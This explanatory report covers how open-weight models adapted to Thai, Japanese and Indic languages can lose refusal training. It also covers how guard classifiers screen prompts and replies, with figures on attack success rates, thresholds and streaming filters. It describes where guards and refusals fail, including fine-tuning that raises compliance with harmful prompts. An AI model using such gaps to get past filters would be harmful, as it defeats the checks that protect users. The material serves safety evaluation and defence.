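# Guard classifiers as a substitute for refusals lost when open-weight models are adapted to Japanese, Thai and Indic languages

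## How national language models are built and where their safety comes from

A national language model is a language model tuned for the language of a particular country or region. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so teams in Thailand, Japan, India and Singapore often start from one that a bigger company has already published, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The published model is the upstream model, and the local one is the adapted model. Upstream companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, but an adapted model may refuse fewer of them. Some developers therefore publish a guard classifier, or guard, alongside the adapted model. The guard is a separate model that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, so that software can block unsafe ones.

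All of this depends on open weights. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine what a language model writes. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Institute of Science Tokyo's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), the release page for a Japanese model, lists as a feature that an organisation can keep the model on its own premises, without worrying about leaks, and tune it for its own tasks. Licences may still set conditions, and the training data may stay private, but whoever downloads the weights decides what other software runs with the model.

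### Base models, instruct models and continued pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets, so it may answer a question or write more questions in the same style. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies, and often reward it for the replies people prefer. This produces an instruct model, the kind people chat with. Most refusal behaviour, the learned tendency to decline harmful requests, comes from this later stage, because some of the examples have a refusal as the right reply.

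Institute of Science Tokyo's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) lists both base and instruct versions. The developers mark each instruct version "use this model" and warn against using each base version "unless you have a strong reason".

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on its original task, predicting text, using new text in the target language. An English-centred model learns Thai idiom or Japanese school history this way. The training can also damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, an account of a Southeast Asian model built on Gemma 3, describes this as the main difficulty of the stage. To limit it, the Singapore team carefully mixed the new data with data like the original. Instruction tuning follows, as it did for the upstream company's own chat model, but the local developer chooses the examples.

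### Typhoon 2, step by step

The Thai company SCB 10X released Typhoon 2 in December 2024. Newer models have overtaken it, but its paper describes in unusual detail how the models were built, and its guard classifier was released with them. *Typhoon 2* (Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) started from the base versions of four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (weights), and one Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion.

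The Typhoon 2 team first gathered Thai text from 40 packages of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This yielded about 3 terabytes, or some 200 billion tokens, and removing duplicates and poor pages left 44 billion. From these the team had picked 5 billion for earlier Typhoon models, and for Typhoon 2 it added another 12 billion, using small classifiers that scored pages for Thai cultural content, educational value and general quality. The team trained one of these classifiers with toxic pages and junk sites as examples of what to reject. This filtering changes the training data but does not teach the model to refuse requests.

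English made up half of the final mixture, to limit forgetting. Continued pretraining then ran on a single machine with eight H100 graphics processors, much less hardware than training from scratch requires. The team updated every weight in the models of up to 8 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model it used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. On ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 45.8 to 51.2, and the Qwen model's from 55.7 to 58.9.

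For instruction tuning, the team assembled roughly 400,000 general examples, mostly from public English datasets and a new bilingual set that trains the model to follow constraints. It also added examples covering mathematics, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. With output randomness set high, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stayed in Thai in only 11.2% of its replies, compared with 98% for the Typhoon 2 model of the same size. The score on a Thai instruction-following test rose from 58.0 to 72.6. These gains would give a Thai bank or ministry reason to prefer the adapted model.

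The paper's list of instruction data has no category for refusals, though the public datasets it includes, such as Tulu 3, may contain some. The full results for the text models cover instruction following, conversation, staying in Thai, tool use, mathematics and code, but not refusals. The team started from base models, which did not have Meta's or Alibaba's own instruction tuning.

The 70-billion-parameter model is a partial exception. After tuning it, the team merged it with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's official chat model. The merge took each model's weight differences from their common ancestor, the Llama 3.1 70B base model, and added them together. It kept all of Typhoon's differences and a fifth of Meta's, with Meta's share mostly in the early layers. This may have restored some of Meta's refusal training, but the team chose the merge for other reasons and judged it by other tests.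 The Thai instruction score rose from 78.4 to 81.5.

The paper's section on safety covers Typhoon2-Safety, a small classifier that is separate from the language models and built on the multilingual text model mDeBERTa-v3. It marks prompts and replies as harmful or not, including on subjects that are sensitive in Thailand, such as the monarchy. SCB 10X gave it its own repository on Hugging Face, the site where people download the models.

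### The adapted models of late 2026

Since then, the upstream models have changed and the recipes have come to vary more. The current Japanese releases, both from February 2026, are Institute of Science Tokyo's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) and GPT-OSS Swallow, which adapts an open-weight model from OpenAI. In Southeast Asia, the newest general model is AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, from May 2026. In Thailand, iApp Technology released *OpenThai2.0* (2026), built on Qwen3.8, at the end of August. SCB 10X's latest general text model appears to be Typhoon 2.5, which is still the Typhoon version iApp Technology uses for comparison. For Hindi, *Nanda Family* presents two models adapted from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

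Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, India, trained its 30- and 105-billion-parameter models from scratch, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026* (2026), so they had no refusals from an earlier model to lose. Its translation model, however, is adapted from Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

Developers often switch upstream models. The Swallow project began with Llama 2 in December 2023 and has since used Mistral, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, according to a chronology by AIST, the Japanese research institute that co-develops Swallow. Google DeepMind reports that SCB 10X looked for a replacement for its 70-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 because running it cost $0.88 per million tokens, and chose Gemma 3 over Qwen3, which tended to "overthink". Typhoon 2.5 nevertheless uses Qwen3. Each switch changes the refusal behaviour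 that the adapted model could inherit, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

Continued pretraining is no longer universal either. AI Singapore put its previous Qwen model through about 100 billion tokens of it, according to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), but made version 4.5 with only merging and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one's output. *SiamGPT* (2025) describes a Thai model made from Qwen3 by instruction tuning alone. ThaiLLM, part of a national programme, still uses continued pretraining. Its 8-billion-parameter version is a base model, trained from Qwen3's base on about 63 billion more tokens, according to *ThaiLLM-8B info*. Users must do the instruction tuning themselves, so they also decide whether the model will refuse anything.

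### Refusals in the weights, guards in the software

One protection against harmful requests is the refusal behaviour trained into a model's weights. Every copy of the weights includes it, and it needs no extra software, although further training can weaken it. Instructions to the model can also draw on this behaviour. In the sample code for SCB 10X's *Typhoon2.5-Qwen3-4B*, the opening message instructs the model to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", but anyone who runs the code can delete that line.

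A guard runs in the software around the model. As an input filter, it checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and as an output filter, it checks the reply before it reaches the user. If the guard detects harm, the software sends a stock message instead of an answer. Adding a guard does not change the model, which runs just as well without one. An optional guard is one published with or beside a model that can run without it.

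AI Singapore states that SEA-LION version 4.5 "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety tuning and take their own security measures. The statement describes work AI Singapore did not do and does not report how the model behaves in tests, so the model may well have kept some refusals from Qwen. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page lists its guard models, called SEA-Guard, as a separate collection.

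The word "guardrail" can mean either a separate filter or safety training in the model's weights. The note for version 2.0.2 of OpenThai 2.0 lists "a Thai-language safety guardrail" without explaining how it works. It also reports that the model makes slightly more errors when reading printed text. A separate filter is unlikely to cause such errors, so iApp Technology probably trained the guardrail into the weights.

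Developers who rely on a separate guard face the questions of whether it makes up for the lost refusals in systems that run it, and how useful it is when anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

### Measuring a guard on 100 prompts

The first question needs numbers, and the research uses five of them. Suppose that a tester sends a guard 100 prompts, 40 harmful and 60 harmless, with these invented results:

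| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Recall is the share of the harmful prompts that the guard flags: 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, 30 of 36, or 83%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flags, here 6 of 60, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

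F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this guard it comes to 79%. The same arithmetic works for replies.

F1 is the usual headline figure, and the one that Pipatanakul and colleagues give for Typhoon2-Safety. It doesn't show how many harmful prompts got through, because a guard that misses many harmful prompts can have the same F1 as one that flags too many harmless ones. F1 also depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. Suppose the guard from the table screens 10,000 prompts to a public chatbot, only 100 of them harmful. If its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it flags 75 harmful prompts and 990 harmless ones, and its precision drops to 7% and its F1 to 13%.

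Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful reply from the whole system, including any guard. Suppose the official chat model gives harmful replies to 4 of 40 harmful prompts, a rate of 10%, and the adapted model to 20, a rate of 50%. If the guard filters inputs with 75% recall, it blocks 30 of the prompts and only 10 reach the adapted model. If the model gives harmful replies to five of those, the rate is 12.5%, close to the official model's rate without a guard. If it gives harmful replies to all ten, the rate is 25%. The guard's recall is the same in both cases, so the difference depends on how many of the prompts missed by the guard the model also fails to refuse.

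## Whether adaptation removes refusals, and by what route

The attack success rates in the example above were invented. Few researchers have compared real adapted models with official chat models, and their results do not show that adaptation consistently removes refusals. A Thai test of 24 models showed no consistent difference between upstream and adapted models. In a Japanese test, the ranking of one upstream model and two adapted ones depended on the measure used. Other experiments show that further training can sharply weaken refusals in some models, so developers can't assume that refusals will survive adaptation.

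An adapted model may refuse too little for three reasons. The developer may have started from a base model, which was not trained to refuse, or may have started from an instruct model and weakened its refusals through further training. The

upstream company's own chat model may also refuse unreliably in the target language, in which case the weakness predates the adaptation.

### Starting from a base model

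The instruction data the developer adds mostly determines which requests an adapted model of this kind refuses, as with most of the Typhoon 2 models.

LLM-jp, a Japanese project, trained its own model from scratch and at first included no refusals in the instruction data. *Building Safety on Japanese LLM* (Sekine, 2025) reports that the model wrote natural Japanese and answered questions, but when the team asked it for brutal methods of murder, it listed ten and ended with a remark about the importance of safety. After the team added safety examples to the instruction data, the model declined the same question.

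Strictly speaking, a model like this has lost no refusals. Comparing it with the official chat model still matters, because a bank or ministry would probably run the official model if the adapted one did not exist.

### Training over an instruct model

Some developers start from the official chat model. According to the model card for the Swallow team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), version 0.2 of the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team continued pretraining it on Japanese and English text, then tuned it on the team's own instruction data. Both rounds of training could weaken Meta's refusals. Few of the web pages, encyclopedia articles and code files used in continued pretraining contain an assistant declining a request, so that stage does little to preserve refusals.

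According to the Swallow model card, the team has not tuned the models for safety, but the instruction data may have restored some refusals. Much of that data consists of questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with new answers generated by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, then Meta's largest chat model. If the larger model refused some of the questions, the Swallow model learned from those refusals too. The card reports many tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation but none of safety, so it doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

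There is more direct evidence that continued pretraining damages chat training in general. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain text in seven languages, including Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. The training was light, with at most 250,000 documents per language and updates to only the vocabulary weights and the top and bottom two layers, but the models still became much worse at following English instructions. Blending the original chat model back in raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 14 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama, but both stayed below their original scores. The study did not test refusals, but they are probably at risk too because they come from the same stage of training.

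### Weak refusals in the upstream model

Official chat models often refuse less reliably outside English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, put 572 harmful prompts to three unmodified instruct models in 14 languages. These are the attack success rates for English, Japanese and Thai:

| Official chat model | English | Japanese | Thai |
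|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 22.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 5.4% | 4.5% |

The researchers translated the prompts by machine, translated the replies back into English and had a guard classifier, WildGuard, judge them. Errors at any of these steps could shift the figures by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain all of the gap for Llama, whose rate in Japanese is 13 times its rate in English.

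Because of this gap, an adapted model should be compared with the official chat model on the same prompts in the same language. Suppose a Japanese model adapted from Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 25% of these prompts in Japanese. Compared with Meta's English figure, nearly all of those replies would seem to result from refusals lost in adaptation, but the model would be no worse than Meta's own model in Japanese. A guard that cut the rate to 10% would more than make up for the adaptation.

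Very small models can comply with harmful prompts less often in Hindi than in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B Instruct complied with 34.5% of harmful prompts in English and 23.0% in Hindi. For Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 30.2% and 16.6%. The likely reason is that the models' Hindi was too poor to produce coherent harmful answers. Adaptation could therefore also raise the attack success rate by making a model fluent enough in Hindi to answer harmful requests it previously couldn't, even if its tendency to refuse has not changed.

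### Carrying refusals over with a chat vector

A developer who starts from a base model can still borrow the upstream company's chat training, without repeating it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, do this by adding and subtracting weights:

chat vector = official chat model − upstream base model

adapted chat model = upstream base model after continued pretraining + chat vector

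The chat vector contains every change that the company's later training made to the base model, including the changes that produce refusals. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 in the official chat model, so its entry in the chat vector is 0.12. If continued pretraining on Japanese text moves the base model's weight to 0.47, adding the vector gives 0.59. The developer does the same for every weight, which takes far less computing than training. The method works only if the changes for language and the changes for chat still work when combined, which has to be tested.

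Huang and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 13B, using 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese for continued pretraining. To measure harm, they had each model continue about 2,200 unfinished passages, more than half of them chosen for being likely to draw out toxic text. An automatic tool, Perspective API, then scored the continuations from 0 to 1:

| Starting model | Further steps | Toxicity score |
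|---|---|---|
| Base | Continued pretraining | 0.16 |
| Base | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning | 0.09 |
| Base | Continued pretraining, chat vector | 0.07 |
| Official chat | Continued pretraining | 0.11 |
| Official chat | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning | 0.08 |

After continued pretraining alone, the model that started from Meta's chat model was less toxic than the one that started from the base model, so some of the chat training seems to have survived. Once both had the same instruction tuning, their toxicity was almost equal, at 0.08 and 0.09, so the later tuning mattered more than the starting point in this experiment. Adding the chat vector, without any instruction tuning, gave slightly lower toxicity than either.

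These scores are only indirect evidence about refusals, because completing a passage without insults is a different task from declining to explain how to commit fraud. The table also has no score for the original Llama 2 chat model, so it can't show how much was lost in adaptation. Huang and colleagues do report that their model declines inappropriate requests in the target language.

The merge in the 70-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 was a weaker version of the same operation, because it added only a fifth of Meta's changes. Huang and colleagues also tried adding half of a chat vector to a Chinese model. Without instruction tuning, the model scored 4.61 out of 10 for helpfulness with half the vector and 7.07 with all of it. With instruction tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 7.89 and 7.86. A tuned model can therefore look equally helpful with much less of the vector. These scores don't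 measure refusals, which may depend more on the vector if the local instruction data contains few examples of refusals.

A chat vector also requires both the base and the chat version of the upstream model, and some companies publish only the chat version. Microsoft, for example, withheld the base version of Phi-4 for safety reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed ElChat for such cases. It trains the chat model on text in the local language, then blends each layer with the same layer of the original. Finally, it copies back the original weights for the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends.

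ElChat and the chat vector were compared on three safety tests translated into the seven languages. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. On TruthfulQA, ElChat scored higher than the chat vector with both upstream models. The gap was 13 points with Llama 3.1, where ElChat scored 1.4 points above the unadapted chat model and the chat vector scored 11 points below it. On the two hate-speech tests, the chat vector often scored higher than ElChat, by up to 6 points.

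Both methods beat the unadapted chat models on the hate-speech tests, possibly because adaptation improved the models' understanding of the languages. The three tests show that ElChat is the steadier method for truthfulness and toxicity, but none of them includes requests for help with anything harmful, so they don't show which method preserves more refusals.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

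The clearest evidence that ordinary training can weaken refusals comes from fine-tuning, which is much shorter than continued pretraining and uses instructions with replies instead of plain text. Hawkins and colleagues generated 1,000 harmless English examples and checked by hand that none dealt with safety. They translated the set into eight other languages, including Hindi but not Thai or Japanese. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small instruct models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on each version separately. They then tested each tuned model on 440 harmful prompts covering 44 topics, in English and in the language it was tuned on.

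The largest change the researchers highlight was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after tuning on Portuguese examples. Tuning in languages other than English generally made the same model comply with fewer harmful prompts in English, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

Results for the smallest models after tuning in Hindi varied even more:

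| Model | English prompts, before and after | Hindi prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The fall for Qwen is probably not an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests after tuning. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that training had damaged the model. Llama's rate in Hindi fell when the tuning changed the model more strongly, but rose slightly, to 25.3%, with a gentler setting. Gemma's rate in Hindi rose by a similar amount under both settings.

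The researchers also found that scores on a short version of MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did not predict changes in compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rose in some models as their scores fell and in others as their scores rose. Better results on Thai or Japanese exams therefore do not guarantee that an adapted model still refuses such requests.

The size of the change inside a model did not reliably predict the change in its compliance with harmful prompts either. Hawkins and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity over 44 harmful prompts and over 44 harmless ones, and used the difference as a marker of how the model separates the two. English tuning shifted this marker most in five of the six models, but often changed their compliance little. Smaller shifts from tuning in other languages accompanied higher compliance in the Llama models and lower compliance in Gemma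 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The same training data can therefore have opposite effects on different upstream models, which matters for projects such as Swallow and Typhoon that switch between them.

A smaller experiment used gentler tuning on larger models, closer in size to national models. After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with more harmful English prompts, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied with fewer.

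None of this measures the effect of continued pretraining. Typhoon 2's continued pretraining used billions of tokens of plain text, while the fine-tuning study used 1,000 short examples of an assistant doing what the user asked. The study's method is closer to the instruction tuning that follows continued pretraining, or that developers use alone, as they did for SiamGPT. The fourfold rise shows that harmless instruction data can weaken refusals badly, but it doesn't establish a typical figure for national models.

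### Upstream and adapted models in Thai

The broadest comparison of finished models is *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful prompts in Thai. Just under half of the prompts are translated from an English set, Do-Not-Answer, and the rest deal with Thai matters such as local slang, fake news, etiquette and the monarchy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each reply as harmful or not, and a model's attack success rate is the average of the two judges' figures. Gemini generally gave lower rates, but the two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.974). The team also trained a cheaper classifier to stand in for the judges.

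Closed commercial models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did well, and most open-weight models did worse. But SeaLLMs-v3-7B, which is tuned for Southeast Asian languages, was about as safe as the closed models, so local adaptation is evidently compatible with a low attack success rate. Within a model family, larger models were consistently safer than smaller ones. Attack prompts about Thai matters succeeded more often than general ones, so a test made only of translated English prompts would overstate the safety of most of these models.

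Ukarapol and colleagues compared upstream models with their Thai and Southeast Asian versions and found no consistent trend. They suggest that the outcome depends on the training data, including whether developers add safety examples or filter out harmful text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the data.

Per-model figures need to be read carefully. SCB DataX's *ThaiSafetyBench Leaderboard* lists an overall rate of 10.99% for the 70-billion-parameter Typhoon 2, but rates of 11.48% to 19.47% in the six risk areas. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every area if both cover the same prompts, so at least one of these figures is wrong or covers different prompts.

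The comparison also can't show what continued pretraining did. Ukarapol and colleagues call the upstream models "base" models, but most of those they tested are instruct versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Typhoon 2, for example, share a base model but had different instruction tuning. If Typhoon refused less, the cause could be the Thai text, the missing refusal examples or both. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the merge with Meta's chat model is another possible influence.

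The origin of the prompts may also favour some of the adapted models. About 19% come from Thai data that, according to Ukarapol and colleagues, had already been used for safety alignment in Typhoon 2. If they mean the language models and not just the guard published with them, those models were trained on part of the test. The benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

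### Human ratings in Japanese

Human raters have compared Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct with two Japanese models of the same size from the Llama 3 family, Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B and Llama-3-Swallow-8B-Instruct. *LLMの安全性における大規模人手評価* (高橋, 鈴木 and 関根, 2025; Takahashi, Suzuki and Sekine, "Large-scale human evaluation of LLM safety") reports ratings of 12 models' answers to 183 questions from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset. Three people rated each answer from 1 (seriously harmful) to 5 (safe and very useful), with 3 for an answer that was safe but useless.

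The order of the three models depends on how the answers are scored. The human rankings come from 高橋 and colleagues, and the automatic one from Sekine, who compared human ratings with those of an automatic evaluator:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers, human raters | ELYZA 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Swallow 8B |
| Average score, human raters | Swallow 8B | ELYZA 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
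| Average score, automatic evaluator | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Swallow 8B | ELYZA 8B |

Each model ranks first once, second once and last once. An answer counts as harmful in the first row if at least two of the three raters gave it a 1 or 2. By that measure, one adapted model did better than Meta's and the other did worse, but both did better by average human score.

Part of the explanation is that the average also depends on usefulness. A safe answer in a foreign language could score no higher than 3, so a model would lose points for declining a Japanese question in English. Adaptation can therefore raise the average without making a model refuse more often.

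Some of the harmful answers are also factual errors or omissions rather than failures to refuse. One user asked whether a high reading for HDL, a measure of cholesterol, was a good sign. The model replied that HDL was a test for male sexual dysfunction, which the guidelines count as harmful because the main point is false. Another user wanted to dry a wet cat in a tumble dryer. A reply that recommended towels without mentioning the danger also counts as harmful. Better knowledge of Japanese could prevent some answers like these without making the model less willing to help with a crime.

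The differences may also be too small to distinguish from chance. Sekine notes that where the human and automatic rankings disagree, the differences are less statistically significant. With 183 questions, a harmful-answer rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Swallow did better than all three smaller models on every measure. The study did not include Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, so this result doesn't show whether adaptation helped or harmed the larger model. As in the Thai test, the better scores may reflect size alone.

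### Separating the causes

These comparisons between published models mix the effects of the starting model, the local text, the instruction data and any merging. To isolate the effect of continued pretraining, a researcher would have to train the base and instruct versions of one upstream model on the same text, then give both the same instruction data. Testing refusals in English and the target language after each step would show where they weaken. Huang and colleagues came close to this design with their Chinese models, but they measured toxicity rather than refusals.

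A developer who starts from an instruct model can run a simpler version of the test by giving the same harmful prompts to three versions they already have: the model before continued pretraining, after it, and after instruction tuning. For Thai, 1,889 of the ThaiSafetyBench prompts are public. The team withheld the prompts about the monarchy to comply with Thai regulations, so a developer would need to write new ones to test that subject.

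## How a guard screens a conversation, and how blocking differs from refusing

A guard works the same way regardless of what weakened an adapted model's refusals. Suppose a Thai bank runs a chatbot on an adapted model, with a guard filtering both inputs and outputs. One user asks it for a text message that looks like it comes from the bank and tricks people into entering their passwords. Another asks for an example of such a message, to teach their parents what to watch for. The first request is plainly harmful, while the second is borderline because a good answer would contain much of the text the first user wants.

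### Two prompts on their way through the system

To screen a prompt with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard from Meta, the software first inserts it into a template. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that the template contains a list of 14 categories of unsafe content, the conversation, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name any categories violated. The fraudster's request belongs under S2, non-violent crimes, which includes scams. If the guard returns "unsafe" and "S2", the software does not send the prompt to the chat model.

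A guard could either block the parents' example or let it through. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, finds two approaches in the public test sets. Some follow "trust-but-verify" and let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will answer them safely, while others follow "prevent-at-source" and stop such prompts early, even if the answer might have been harmless. The assumption behind "trust-but-verify" is weaker for a model that has lost refusals, so a developer who lets borderline prompts reach such a model needs a good output filter.

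Meta's template requires the output filter to receive the user's prompt as context for the model's reply. The model might write the same fake message for both users, and only the prompt shows what it is for. If the input filter misses the fraudster's request, the model might still refuse it, but if the model complies, the output filter is the last chance to stop the message.

Amazon's guardrail service replaces flagged content with "blocked messaging" that the developer wrote in advance, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. According to documentation from agentgateway, software that routes requests to AI models, the user's app receives the text with an error code, 403 by default. The user who wanted to protect their parents may not learn what was wrong with the question.

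Some guards check only one side of the conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, presents a guard that checks prompts but not replies. If this guard misses the fraudster's prompt, only the model's own refusal or another filter can prevent the harm.

### Guards that work from a written policy

A generative guard is a language model trained to write a verdict. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set out a design that many later guards follow. They labelled 13,997 prompts and replies and used three quarters of them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. The guard's input has four parts: the written guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for the answer.

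In some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the guidelines and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the guard to judge only by the categories on the list. A developer can therefore remove or rewrite a category without retraining, but the guard will probably let through harmful content that the list doesn't cover. The default list may also forbid too much. For example, a bank would probably have to narrow Meta's category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice before its chatbot could discuss loans.

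Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. To find such cases, the Qwen team trained stricter and looser versions of the guard on data with different shares of safe examples, and applied the label where the versions disagreed. A developer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For replies, the guard also reports whether the model refused.

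The developer supplies the whole policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and gives a verdict along with its reasoning. Developers change what it blocks by editing the policy. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) provides ready-written policies for young users that developers can insert.

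The reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For some subjects, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall to find relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

### Small encoders

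An encoder takes text as input and outputs numbers instead of text, so it takes little compute to run. Examples include Typhoon2-Safety, which Pipatanakul and colleagues trained on texts of up to 1,280 tokens, and the classifier that Ukarapol and colleagues trained to stand in for their judges. The second classifier takes the prompt and reply joined together, and its limit of 256 tokens for both cuts off much of a long reply.

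An encoder of this kind learns from labelled examples, so its policy exists only in the labels that people or models assigned. If a Thai developer decides that a type of question about the monarchy is acceptable after all, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain the encoder, because there is no written policy to edit.

### Moving the threshold

Both designs can produce a score, which the software compares with a threshold. An encoder outputs the score directly. For Llama Guard, the score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe". *chakoshi* (Arai, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese guard built on Gemma 2 9B that scores text from 0 to 1. In its example, a harassing message scores 0.89 and counts as unsafe, while a harmless exchange scores 0.13.

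Suppose the guard in the earlier example of 100 prompts used a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds might give these results, also invented:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 1 of 60 | 2% |

If the fraudster's prompt scores 0.89 and the parents' example 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 correctly blocks the first and allows the second, but it also lets through half of the harmful prompts. A lower threshold blocks more harmless prompts, and their number grows with traffic. On the public chatbot with 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would block 15 more harmful prompts and 1,485 more harmless ones.

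The right setting depends on what the developer counts as harmful. On Aegis, an English set of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Arai and colleagues plan blind tests with each customer to choose a threshold, because users disagree about what is harmful. For the same purpose, Amazon's service has a detect mode that records what the guard would have flagged without blocking anything.

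Some guards are hard to adjust this way. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of instructions to robots, found that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's scores cluster so close to 1 that a 1% false positive rate required a threshold within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts also changed between runs, so the researchers ran the guard three times and used the majority verdict.

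### Checking a reply while the model is writing it

Chatbots usually show a reply as the model writes it. A guard that needs the complete reply either makes the user wait or checks the text after the user has read it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two compromises. The default mode holds back each chunk of the reply until the guard has checked it, which causes a delay. The other mode shows chunks immediately and checks them in the background, so the user may see harmful text before the guard cuts off the rest.

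Rechecking a growing reply also takes a lot of compute. If the model writes 320 tokens and the guard rereads everything after each 32, the guard processes 1,760 tokens in total. The Qwen team therefore built a second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, which classifies each token as it arrives without reprocessing the earlier ones. To avoid false alarms, it flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

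Training it required labels for the exact point where a reply becomes harmful. The team cut replies off after each token and had several language models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a larger model classified the unfinished text itself as unsafe, the team labeled that token as the start of the harm.

The streaming version's average accuracy was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete text. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the first flag fell in the same sentence that human annotators had chosen. The remaining weakness is that a streaming guard has to judge text before the rest of the reply exists. An example for the worried parents might begin with the fake message and only then point out the spelling mistake and the false web address. A guard that checks the complete reply can take that explanation into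 account when it judges the message.

### What a block can't do

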